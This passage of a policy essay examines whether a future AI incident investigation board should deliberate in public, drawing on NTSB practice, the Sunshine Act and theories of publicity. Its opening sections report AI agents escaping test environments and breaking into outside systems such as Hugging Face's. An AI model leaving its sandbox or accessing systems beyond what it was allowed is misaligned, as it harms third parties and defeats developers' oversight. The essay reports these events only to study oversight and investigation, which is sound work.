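# Whether AI incident investigations should deliberate in public

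## What is an AI incident investigation, and which parts of it could be public?

An AI incident investigation examines how and why an AI system caused serious harm or nearly did. The practice comes from transport and heavy industry, where specialist government agencies investigate plane crashes, derailments and chemical explosions and publish what they learn. The best known of these agencies in the United States is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). AI has no such agency yet. Calls for one grew in the summer of 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision) got out of their developers' test environments and broke into the computers of outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models.

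Whoever designs such an agency has to decide how much of its work outsiders may see. Few people object to publishing the final report. The dispute is about deliberation, the earlier stage when the people responsible for the findings weigh the evidence together and decide what to conclude. Deliberation is open when outsiders can watch it live, or can soon afterwards read a transcript that names the speakers. The NTSB deliberates in front of an audience. Critics of open deliberation expect people to keep doubts and unpopular views to themselves when the public is watching. They also expect displacement, meaning that the real discussion moves to a closed room and the open meeting becomes a formality.

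### Incidents, near misses and investigators

Much recent work starts from definitions by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) builds on them, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) adopts them in its proposal for a voluntary reporting hub. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legally protected rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". A near miss is a hazard in which something went wrong but no harm followed. For example, it is a near miss if an agent breaks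 out of a test environment and engineers stop it before it reaches anyone else's server. A badly secured test environment from which nothing has yet escaped is a hazard but not a near miss.

An incident investigation body establishes how and why such an event happened and recommends changes, without deciding guilt or damages. A regulator writes rules and can order a company to obey them. Prosecutors try to prove a crime, and civil claimants sue to recover their losses. All of them may take up the same event at once. Hugging Face reported its breach to law enforcement, and several attorneys general took an interest, according to Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* covers their *Guardian* article of early September 2026.

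Some designs merge these roles. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give one US agency the power both to gather information about an incident and to make AI providers change their security and safety procedures. The agency could act on its findings immediately, but every company would have reason to treat the investigator as an adversary. A September 2026 bill from Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would keep the roles separate. Its board would work "without assigning legal fault or liability", as Johnson (2026) reported in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. Wording like that binds only the board. Prosecutors and claimants' lawyers can still use whatever it publishes unless the law adds a privilege, a rule that keeps certain records out of court or out of public release.

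### From notification to follow-up

An investigation starts when somebody notifies the authorities. The public may learn at the same time, much later or never. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency. The company learned of the breach in August and, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing a general inbox. OpenAI confirmed the breach publicly about two weeks later.

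The next stage is preserving evidence, which is urgent because companies delete logs and update models. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator of an AI agent needs: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. The logs can include the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require companies to preserve forensic records, including telemetry and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to Rep. Lieu's office. Publishing the weights would give the model to anyone who wanted it, so most of this stage has to stay closed. A public list of what the company has preserved would avoid that risk and let outsiders notice gaps.

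Investigators then interview engineers, managers and the people affected. They can do this in private or at a public hearing under oath. They can also interview privately and release transcripts later, with or without de-identification (removing details that would reveal the speaker or their organization).

During the analysis, staff reconstruct the sequence of events and test explanations against the evidence. At this point, an agency can publish the raw evidence and keep its reasoning private for now. The NTSB put more than 19,000 pages of evidence into a public docket during its year-long inquiry into the January 2025 midair collision near Washington.

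Deliberation and voting are separate steps, so members can argue in private and then vote in public, with dissents on the record. They can also vote in writing on circulated papers, which US agencies call notation voting, but then there is no meeting for the public to watch.

The report can be published in full, with redactions, or not at all. Follow-up is the last stage, in which the body checks whether anyone acted on its recommendations. The NTSB does this publicly. The collision inquiry produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations, and when Congress took up the ALERT Act in response, the board announced that the bill fell short of its recommendations.

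An agency can make each stage public or private independently of the others. Criminal courts take evidence in public, but juries deliberate in secret. The NTSB conducts most interviews in private and debates its conclusions in public. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which a 2021 executive order established to examine major cybersecurity failures, gathered evidence and deliberated in private, then published its report. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) divides that board's work into choosing the incident, investigating it, and writing the report and recommendations. The choice of incident could also be public or private, and a board that never explains why it passed over an incident keeps an important decision from the public.

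### Two claims about candor

Candor means saying what one knows or thinks, including doubts, mistakes and unpopular views. A chilling effect is a loss of candor that comes from expecting one's words to become public or to be used against somebody. People who oppose openness in investigations often use the term for two separate claims about different people.

One claim is that an engineer who expects their interview to be used in a lawsuit will volunteer less, and that a company expecting its incident report to reach the newspapers will write it with lawyers' help or find reasons not to file it. This claim applies to notification, evidence and interviews. If it is right, the remedies are legal, such as privilege for statements, de-identification, or amnesty for those who report early.

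The other claim concerns the investigators. Board members may hesitate to ask a question that shows ignorance, to change their minds, or to defend a finding that will anger a powerful company if their remarks are published under their names. This claim is about deliberation, so legal protection for witnesses does not address it. The remedies would be closed meetings, delayed transcripts, or secure terms of office for members.

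Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the other. Pilots might report their errors more freely when promised confidentiality, but we would learn little from that about whether a five-member board reasons worse on camera. The two claims are still connected, because members who deliberate in public will refer to what witnesses told them, so an open meeting can expose a private interview. If the agency has already put the transcripts in a public docket, the meeting can do the witnesses little further harm.

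AI changes the balance somewhat because much of the evidence is machine records. The prospect of publication doesn't change what an agent's log already contains, but it can affect what a company chooses to keep and hand over. Ezell and colleagues point out that current AI incident databases are voluntary and so usually lack sensitive material such as chains of thought. A legal duty to preserve records would ease that part of the problem, but it would help less with what only people know, such as who raised a warning and why nobody acted on it.

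### Reporting duties and bills in late 2026

Several laws now oblige AI developers to notify somebody when things go badly wrong, and Congress has further bills before it.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours where there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
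| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; applies from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties apply since August 2025 | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days by severity |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | US Department of Commerce | 72 hours |
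| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in the House, June 2026 | US Department of Commerce | 7 days |

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary with anonymized and aggregated information. The threshold for reporting is also high. Loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach therefore fell outside the law, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained.

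New York's law shares much of California's design but has a shorter deadline. Developers must publish their safety frameworks but may redact them, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety.

The EU's AI Act requires authorities that receive incident information to protect trade secrets, source code and the conduct of their own inspections. A separate article, on high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, requires providers to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could hinder a later investigation of causes. Few companies have to comply with that article yet, because EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. The EU rules do not require an independent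 investigation after such a notice. They also do not require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

The FRONTIER Act would cover more incidents. Three of its four reporting triggers require no harm, and one of those three is loss of control of a model, so an escape from a test environment would probably qualify. Reports would go through a confidential channel that members of the public could also use. According to a news report on Rep. Lieu's website, the bill would require outside security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, and would create a new post in the department to oversee AI security. It would also override the incident-reporting rules of California and New York. The bill gives Commerce no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents, so the department would depend on what the developer chose to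 include in its report.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the narrower AI Incident Reporting Act. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), companies would have to report attempts by a model to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, unauthorized access to weights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats. In the most serious cases, the Commerce Department would have to tell Congress within 48 hours. The public might then learn of the incident through Congress, though nothing guarantees it. In the press release *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, Moran's office said the bill would close a gap, since the country had no formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong.

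### Proposals for an investigation body

All these measures concern the first stage, notification. The idea of a body to carry out the later stages predates the 2026 breaches. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called for an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. In spring 2026 the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training program, drew up an investigation framework for a state office in Utah. StateScoop described the framework in *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*

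Arnold and Llerena's proposal is the closest to the NTSB. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, has staff able to examine the systems involved, and can bring in outside experts such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and published a report on the Hugging Face breach. They argue that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise, and that the only outsiders to examine that breach did so, as far as they know, "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". To protect developers, investigations would open only on clear triggers and cover only the incident, one agency would have priority over others, and the law would protect certain confidential information.

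Later in September the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, which makes seven recommendations. Kara would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and would require independent investigations of the serious ones. Governments would specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable attribution of agents, so that investigators can tell whose agent did what. The brief also proposes pilot schemes for a safe harbor, a promise of lenient treatment for those who come forward, to encourage early and candid reports. Developers would have to plan how to fix their failures, with checks that they did so, and the lessons would go to the whole industry. The safe harbor addresses the claim about witnesses and companies, but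 none of the seven recommendations covers how investigators would deliberate among themselves.

Senators have proposed two designs. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose members agency heads would choose. It reached the Senate on July 21, and the American Institute of Physics bill tracker lists no co-sponsors. Senator Markey's bill would instead create a board of five members, no more than three from one party, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms. The board could subpoena witnesses, and its remit would include near misses. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported another proposal, this one bipartisan, in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

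No government appears to have created such a body by early December 2026. The United States had a similar one, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it had no subpoena power or statutory basis. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, partway through its inquiry into the Salt Typhoon intrusions at telecommunications companies. After the Hugging Face incident, a coalition letter called for a one-off substitute, an independent federal investigation with outside auditors (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). Congress remains divided over whether a new law is necessary. At a House subcommittee hearing on December 2, members suggested that existing legislation may suffice (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). House Democrats, meanwhile, signaled that they plan to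 investigate AI companies themselves (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

Open deliberation has hardly figured in this debate. The passages that Common Dreams quotes from Arnold and Llerena concern the power to compel evidence and the duty to tell the public what happened, and Johnson's account of the Markey bill covers the board's membership and powers. But the way members are appointed may decide whether a board deliberates in public, even if nobody argues for it. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires a federal agency to meet in public if it is headed by a body of two or more members, most of them appointed by the President with the Senate's consent. Markey's board fits that description, so its members would have to deliberate in public, subject to the Act's ten exemptions, unless the bill exempts the board. Warner's board would fall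 outside the Act because agency heads pick its members. The difference also matters for the claim about investigators, since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 ended removal protections for agency officials. Members of Markey's board would know that a president could dismiss them over a remark made in an open meeting.

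## Which accident investigators deliberate in public today, and under what rules?

The NTSB and the US Chemical Safety Board deliberate in public because the Sunshine Act requires them to. Britain's air accident investigators do much the same job as the NTSB but hold no public board meetings. This is mostly because boards run the American agencies, while a chief inspector runs the British one.

### What the Sunshine Act requires

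Congress passed the Government in the Sunshine Act in August 1976, four years after Senator Lawton Chiles of Florida introduced the first version. The House approved the final text by 384 votes to none. About 50 agencies must now follow it, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Government in the Sunshine Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. Members of the public may watch a meeting but have no right to take part.

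The U.S. Code defines a "meeting" as deliberations among at least as many members as the agency needs to take action, where those deliberations "determine or result in" the joint conduct of official business. If a five-member board has a quorum of three, two members can weigh a draft finding together without holding a meeting, but three cannot.

An agency must normally announce a meeting a week ahead. It may close all or part of a meeting only if the discussion is likely to disclose information covered by one of ten exemptions. The right-hand column below gives examples of where each exemption might apply in an AI investigation.

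| No. | What a closed session may protect | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified defense or foreign policy secrets | An intrusion by a foreign state |
| 2 | Internal personnel rules and practices | Unlikely to matter |
| 3 | Information that another statute shields | Incident reports that Congress has made confidential |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information | Training methods |
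| 5 | Accusations of crime and formal censure | An employee suspected of stealing model weights |
| 6 | Personal details, where release would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of privacy | Medical records of people harmed |
| 7 | Law enforcement records, where release would do one of six listed harms | Files on a suspected hacker |
| 8 | Supervisory reports on financial institutions | An AI failure at a bank |
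| 9 | Information whose early release would set off financial speculation, endanger a financial institution or frustrate a planned agency action | A planned warning about an unrepaired flaw |
| 10 | Subpoenas, lawsuits and formal adjudications | A demand for a developer's logs |

A board can close a meeting only if a majority of its whole membership votes to do so on the record and the agency's chief lawyer certifies that an exemption applies. Within a day of the vote, the agency must publish each member's vote, a written explanation and a list of the people it expects to attend. In most cases it must also keep a full transcript or recording of the closed session and release any parts the exemptions do not cover. A board can still meet in public when an exemption applies.

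None of the Sunshine Act's ten exemptions protects candor as such. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, has an exemption for internal memoranda that protects an agency's deliberations. Congress left that exemption out of the Sunshine Act because, as ACUS explains, the Act is meant to expose deliberation among an agency's leaders as fully as possible. The closest substitute is the part of the ninth exemption that concerns planned agency actions. In 1989 a federal court refused to let an advisory commission use the equivalent provision to close a meeting so that its members could speak candidly. Under the Act, an AI board could therefore close a meeting to discuss a company's trade secrets, but not to let its members disagree more freely.

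Enforcement of the Sunshine Act is weaker than these procedures suggest. Anyone may sue over an improperly closed meeting, and the agency must then justify the closure. But if the agency loses, the court usually just orders it to release the transcript and not to violate the Act again. ACUS notes that no court has ever reversed an agency's decision because the agency broke the Act in reaching it.

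### How the Supreme Court narrowed "meeting"

The leading case began with conferences between members of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and European and Canadian regulators. The commissioners hoped to persuade the Europeans to accept more competition in overseas telecommunications. ITT, an established carrier that opposed the new competitors, argued that the conferences had to be public. Three commissioners attended, too few for a quorum of the full seven-member commission but enough for one of its telecommunications committee.

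In *FCC v. ITT World Communications, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against ITT. The committee's only delegated power was to approve applications from carriers, and it had considered none at the conferences. The FCC also had not convened the conferences and did not control them. The Court added that Congress meant to leave room for informal background discussions in which members clarify issues and hear each other's views. A discussion counts as a meeting only if it focuses on specific proposals or issues closely enough that members are likely to form "reasonably firm positions" on business before the agency.

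Under that test, the members of an AI board could attend a private briefing on how agents escape from test environments in general. But once a quorum began discussing a draft finding on why one agent had escaped, the law would require an open session. Outsiders would have trouble checking where one conversation ended and the other began. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule in 1977 that treated any discussion among three or more commissioners as a meeting. The commission later replaced that rule with the Court's narrower wording. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the public had an obvious interest in talks about nuclear safety, and lost in 2000.

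Agencies may also vote in writing without meeting. A federal appeals court held in 1978 that the Act does not prevent this practice, known as notation voting. The evidence on displacement bears on how often agencies do this and whether the Act encouraged it.

### Which AI bodies the law would reach

Senator Markey's proposed five-member board would come under the Act because the President would appoint its members with the Senate's consent. Having only the power to recommend would not exempt it. In the 1990s, judges held that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on safety at nuclear weapons sites, was an "agency" under the Act. Two years later they upheld a rule under which the safety board closed meetings, because its founding statute supplied the grounds required by the third exemption. Congress could write similar confidentiality provisions for an AI board without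 repealing the general duty to meet in public.

An office with one director falls outside the Act because the director would consult staff, decide and sign without needing the agreement of a group of equals. The FRONTIER Act would create a post of this kind in the Commerce Department.

A panel of outside experts might come under a different law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It applies to groups that Congress, the President or an agency sets up to advise the executive branch, if at least one member is not a federal employee. These committees must announce their meetings, hold them in public and make their papers available. The Sunshine Act of 1976 amended this law, and advisory committees now use the Sunshine Act's exemptions to close a session.

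The 1972 law has wide gaps, however. Subcommittees can generally do preparatory work in private if they report to the full committee. A panel made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees is exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security can also exempt a committee, and did so for the Cyber Safety Review Board. If agency heads appointed only government officials to Senator Warner's risk board, neither law would require it to hold open meetings. If they appointed outsiders to give advice, the 1972 law probably would, unless the bill exempted the board.

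### One NTSB case from draft to vote

Much of the work on the January 2025 midair collision near Washington was done before the board met in public. The board had issued two urgent recommendations about the helicopter route in March 2025. Staff had held a three-day, 33-hour investigative hearing that summer and written a draft report of more than 500 pages, which proposed 71 new findings, a probable cause and 48 new recommendations.

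The public docket held most of the raw evidence, including interview transcripts. Hearing testimony normally goes there too. At the end of a May 2026 hearing on the crash of UPS flight 2976, the NTSB (2026) gave parties and witnesses a few weeks to correct the transcript before it was added to the docket. The docket excludes cockpit audio because federal law bars the board from releasing it. Outsiders can therefore use the docket to check the evidence behind a finding, but it does not show how staff debated that finding.

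At the NTSB's board meeting on January 27, 2026, chair Jennifer Homendy told the audience that members and staff were discussing the draft together for the first time (Homendy, 2026, *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*). That was true of the group as a whole, but *An Unofficial Transcript of the Jan. 27, 2026 NTSB Board Meeting Presentations* shows that individuals had been talking for days. By Homendy's count, members had sent staff about 35 amendments the previous afternoon. Staff had already seen and opposed some of them a week earlier. Homendy objected that staff had lost a night's sleep over the amendments, and member Todd Inman objected that staff had not raised their concerns before the meeting. The two then argued on camera about how much notice members should give in future.

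Three of the four serving members took part. The fourth, Tom Chapman, told the audience he had recused himself because American Airlines still gave his family flight privileges and PSA, the airline in the collision, had a corporate relationship with American.

Members changed their proposals during the public deliberation. Member Michael Graham wanted a finding to say that a tower supervisor suffered from "expectation bias". Homendy read out the aviation regulator's definition, a staff specialist agreed that the term did not fit, and they settled on "complacency". Inman proposed a finding that the helicopter's instructor pilot could have prevented the accident by ending the training flight early. He withdrew the proposal after staff replied that the crew would probably have flown home along the same route anyway. Graham dropped a recommendation about controllers' safety alerts after a staff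 expert who had helped him write it explained that he had changed his mind overnight. The members split on whether a warning system still in development "could" or "would" have alerted the helicopter crew. Graham and Inman voted for "could", while Homendy preferred the staff's "would".

All three members also overruled staff in public, voting for a new finding that an assistant controller had put paperwork ahead of watching the traffic. Staff opposed the finding because they preferred to write about the system rather than single out an individual.

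The most important text was nearly finished before the meeting. Staff had drafted a probable cause that concentrated on the helicopter route, the regulator's failure to act on data, heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the Army's weak safety management. Graham moved to replace all of it. He thanked staff and his colleagues for working with him "individually" and said they had gone back and forth for more than a day. The new version added the tower team's loss of awareness and the helicopter crew's ineffective visual separation as causes. In the staff draft, the controllers' workload had been only a contributing factor. Members praised the new text for a few minutes and adopted it unanimously. It matches the probable cause on the NTSB's case page, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*. Viewers could compare the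 two versions and hear some of the reasons for the change, but they did not see the negotiation.

Members could negotiate this way because the board needs a quorum of three to act, and a member who speaks to each colleague in turn never assembles one. The rule came up openly later in the day, when members could not agree on a recommendation about aircraft spacing. Homendy called a 15-minute break, invited staff to come up and said one of the three members would "disappear" so that counsel would not object. Inman returned with new wording, staff agreed to it and the board adopted it without further debate.

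By the end, members had added three findings and two recommendations to the staff's, bringing the totals in the final report to 74 and 50. They adopted the report subject to revisions, which they would review later by written vote. All three reserved the right to file separate statements. According to the NTSB (2026) media advisory, a summary was due within hours and the full report about two weeks later.

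The NTSB debates only a small number of major accidents in public, such as the 2024 destruction of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge by a container ship. It adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, and staff or members settle most such cases without a public meeting. An AI investigation body with a long list of near misses would also have to choose which ones to debate in public.

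### The 2018 exception

Since October 2018 the NTSB's members have been able to meet privately as a full board without using any of the ten exemptions. The U.S. Code's *General organization* section on the agency calls these sessions "nonpublic collaborative discussions" and sets four conditions. Members may not vote or take any other official action. Only members and employees of the board may attend. The general counsel and at least one member from each political party represented on the board must be present.

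Within two business days of a private meeting, the board must publish a list of those present and a summary of the main issues discussed, leaving out anything exempt under the Sunshine Act. If the discussion directly concerns an active investigation, the board publishes them on the day it adopts the final report, so the public would learn of the meeting only once the outcome was settled.

The sponsors justified the change briefly. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Bipartisan NTSB Reauthorization Aims to Modernize and Enhance Transparency* said it would promote collaboration and communication between members, with "robust disclosure requirements", but gave no example of a discussion that the old rule had prevented. The 2018 provision requires a summary but no recording or transcript, and in that respect it requires less disclosure than the Sunshine Act does for an ordinary closed meeting.

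The NTSB's *Non-Public Collaborative Discussion* (2022) is a published summary of a virtual session on August 1, attended by four members, the managing director and two lawyers. They discussed internal board orders, the agency's list of priority safety issues and possible future public meetings, but no accidents. The notes, about a page and a half long, list the questions they considered but attribute no opinion to anyone. In the collision case, Homendy's remark that nobody had yet discussed the draft together implies that the board had not used the exception for it either. One example and one remark are not enough to tell how often members discuss live investigations under the exception.

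Congress has given the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads, an almost identical exception without the party condition, as FindLaw's copy of the statute shows. A bill for an AI board could borrow either version and also provide for a recording to be released later.

### Investigators with other arrangements

The Chemical Safety Board investigates industrial chemical accidents and, like the NTSB, issues recommendations but does not regulate. It has up to five members, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, so the Sunshine Act applies. According to the CSB (2018) transcript, the chair, Vanessa Allen Sutherland, opened an April 2018 business meeting by saying that the members were meeting in open session as the Act required. Three other members took part, and the public could ask questions by telephone. That meeting dealt with operations, but the board has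 also voted on major reports in front of the communities affected, as in 2007, when it approved its report on the Texas City refinery explosion at a public meeting in Texas City.

Much of the board's other business goes through notation votes. Its rules let any member send a notation item to a public meeting, which the board must hold within 90 days. This protects dissenters who want their arguments heard. For more than a year from May 2020, however, the board had only one member, so neither deliberation nor dissent was possible.

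Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport and answers to a chief inspector. Its inspectors gather evidence in private, send a confidential draft to the people and organizations with an interest in it, consider their comments and publish a final report. No board votes on the findings. The report includes the evidence and reasoning that inspectors chose to publish, but it has no equivalent of the "could" and "would" vote to show where they disagreed. An AI investigation office under a single director would probably work the same way unless its founding law said otherwise.

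NASA set up the temporary Columbia Accident Investigation Board after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Homendy recalled in January 2026 that NTSB staff were heavily involved. The board deliberated in private, though it took evidence at public hearings and gave frequent press briefings. It also interviewed witnesses privately and promised them confidentiality so that NASA employees could criticize their managers. Its civilian members went onto the federal payroll, which kept the board outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act and drew press criticism at the time.

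The board's report, published in August 2003, was harsh on NASA, which had created the board. The board concluded that NASA's culture had contributed as much to the accident as the piece of foam that struck the wing. One member, Brigadier General Duane Deal, published a supplement with his own concerns. Private deliberation evidently did not stop the board from reaching an unwelcome conclusion or a member from going further than his colleagues. But the disaster drew intense press and congressional attention, and a panel investigating a less prominent accident might have felt less pressure to be frank.

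### When no report appears

In many countries the public does not even get the final report. Air safety investigations follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, under which a final report is generally due within a year. States publish one for only about half of the accidents they investigate under those rules, according to the International Air Transport Association, an airline trade group. *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters story from November, reports that the association's safety director, Mark Searle, called this unacceptable and said the figure was not improving.

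China has still not published a final report on the 2022 China Eastern crash. India's report on the June 2025 Air India crash, which killed 260 people, had no clear publication date as of mid-November. Hassan Shahidi, who runs the Flight Safety Foundation, said that investigating bodies usually blame a shortage of expert staff for missing reports. Some cases are also politically sensitive, such as when investigators suspect that somebody crashed the plane on purpose.

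Both explanations could apply to AI. Few governments employ people who can reconstruct what an AI agent did, and an incident may involve a national champion or a foreign intelligence service. Aviation has had decades of practice and a treaty that sets out what each state should publish. AI has no such treaty, so a law creating an investigation body would need to set its own deadline for the report and give someone the power to enforce it.

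## Why might being watched improve a committee's judgment, and why might it harm it?

Congress wanted agency leaders to reason in public, so it gave the Sunshine Act no exemption to protect candid discussion. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether people reason better in public, and in recent decades economists have built mathematical models of the question. Nearly all of them accept that an audience changes what committee members say, but they disagree about whether it brings the committee closer to the truth.

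### The case for an audience

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" in his essay "On Publicity", according to WIST's online collection *Quotations by*. Bentham expected officials to behave worse when nobody could see them, and he wanted legislatures to debate in public by default. He allowed exceptions where publicity would help an enemy, hurt innocent people needlessly or punish guilty ones too severely. A board investigating an AI incident could run into any of these, for example when discussing a flaw that attackers could still use or a junior engineer whose small mistake would become widely known.

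In *Considerations on Representative Government*, John Stuart Mill accepted that secret voting is sometimes justified but held that it should be the exception in politics. He argued that a vote gives one person power over others, so the voter owes them an account of how he uses it. He also thought that people who must defend a vote look harder for solid grounds, especially when they are going against the majority. This reasoning applies more clearly to a member of an investigation board, who holds office on the public's behalf, than to an ordinary voter.

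The political theorist Jon Elster argues that publicity helps even when speakers are selfish. As Damele explains in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, selfish speakers still need to persuade neutral listeners, so they present their demands as impartial arguments. Elster calls this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Suppose a board member hopes to work for an AI developer. In an open meeting, the member cannot give that as a reason for going easy on the company and has to offer an argument about the evidence, which colleagues can test. A member who argues that missing logs prove nothing about this company will find it awkward to argue the opposite about its competitor next year.

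Immanuel Kant considered a policy unjust if it would fail as soon as people learned of it. A closed board could in principle apply this version of the publicity test to itself. But Pitseys's *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity* quotes the philosopher David Luban's reply that officials are more likely to choose policies that could withstand publicity if they expect to face it.

Openness can also expose capture, in which officials serve the industry they are supposed to oversee. This risk is high in AI because a few companies employ many of the experts. Viewers who know where a member used to work can look for signs that the member's arguments favor that employer. They are less likely to notice a member who helps a company by staying quiet.

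The remaining benefit, and the easiest to model, is more preparation. *Information acquisition and transparency in committees* (2012) models a committee whose members differ in how efficiently they work and choose how much effort to put into becoming better informed. They put in more effort when the committee is transparent, and correct decisions become more likely.

### What members stop saying

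In 1974 the Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes, but it wrote in the same ruling that "those who expect public dissemination of their remarks may well temper candor". The Court offered this as a lesson of human experience and cited no study.

Better evidence comes from people who tried both arrangements or worked close to them. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 met in secret. Elster quotes James Madison's later explanation that in secret discussion "no man felt himself obliged to retain his opinions" once he had stopped believing them. Madison thought that if members had taken positions in public, they would have felt bound to defend them to stay consistent.

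The French assembly that began work on a constitution two years later met in public. Radical delegates insisted on roll-call votes, which let them and the spectators circulate lists in Paris of those who had opposed radical measures. Many delegates spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear. Elster found no trace of bargaining in the French debates, but much posturing. The Philadelphia records contain some exceptionally good arguments and some very hard bargains, notably a deal between the slaveholding and the trading states. In his view, secrecy improves the discussion that takes place but leads members to discuss less and bargain more.

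Bargaining in private can lead an investigation board to adopt ambiguous findings. Damele describes how Italy's constitutional committees, meeting in private in 1946 and 1947, settled disputes by finding wording that each party could read its own way. For example, Christian Democrats and Communists agreed to call the family a "natural society" without agreeing on what that meant. One member, Amintore Fanfani, withdrew from a motion he had signed, and Damele thinks this would have been very difficult in the public assembly. Ambiguity is a bigger problem in an investigation's findings than in a constitution, because engineers need to know exactly what to fix. In private, the NTSB members who split over "could" and "would" in January 2026 might have found a phrase that covered both.

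People also defer to senior colleagues, even without an audience. In *On Committees of Experts*, the economists Visser and Swank (2005) recall the psychologist Irving Janis's account of the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy's advisers approved in private. Several advisers had serious doubts, and one of them, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, admitted to holding back objections for fear of seeming presumptuous in front of the heads of major government institutions. Opening such a meeting to the public might have made Schlesinger even more cautious, or it might have made the CIA officials promoting the plan more careful about their claims.

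### Chambers on closed doors

In her 2004 article "Behind Closed Doors", the political theorist Simone Chambers considered when closed discussion is better. Chambers wants participants to examine one another's reasons critically, as Socrates did with the people he questioned, and to give reasons the wider public could accept. An audience encourages publicly acceptable reasons, because nobody can openly argue for a private advantage. But it can also weaken critical examination, since speakers start to flatter the crowd, manipulate it or protect their image, which Chambers calls "plebiscitory" reason.

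Committees usually examine arguments better in private, but members of a narrow group may come to accept reasons that nobody outside it would. Chambers's argument therefore favors closed discussion when playing to the crowd is a serious danger and members' views vary enough for them to challenge each other. In comments to the political news site IVN, she added that participants must be ready to justify meeting in private.

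In *Secret Government* (2021), Brian Kogelmann argues that legislators should deliberate behind closed doors, but only if outsiders can hold them to account and the participants are chosen in a particular way. An AI incident board could struggle to meet the second condition. A panel of former employees of three AI companies would know a great deal about AI, but they might share the same blind spots.

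Pitseys, who advised one of the parties during Belgium's negotiations over state reform in 2010 and 2011, accepts that publicity can damage discussion. But he argues that conformity and bargaining also occur in closed meetings, and that nobody has shown them to be milder there. He also objects that the negotiators themselves end up judging whether secrecy has improved their discussion. This objection is weaker against an investigation board if Congress decides in advance which sessions to close, and stronger against the NTSB's 2018 exception, which lets members decide when to meet privately.

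### Judging one expert: Prat's model

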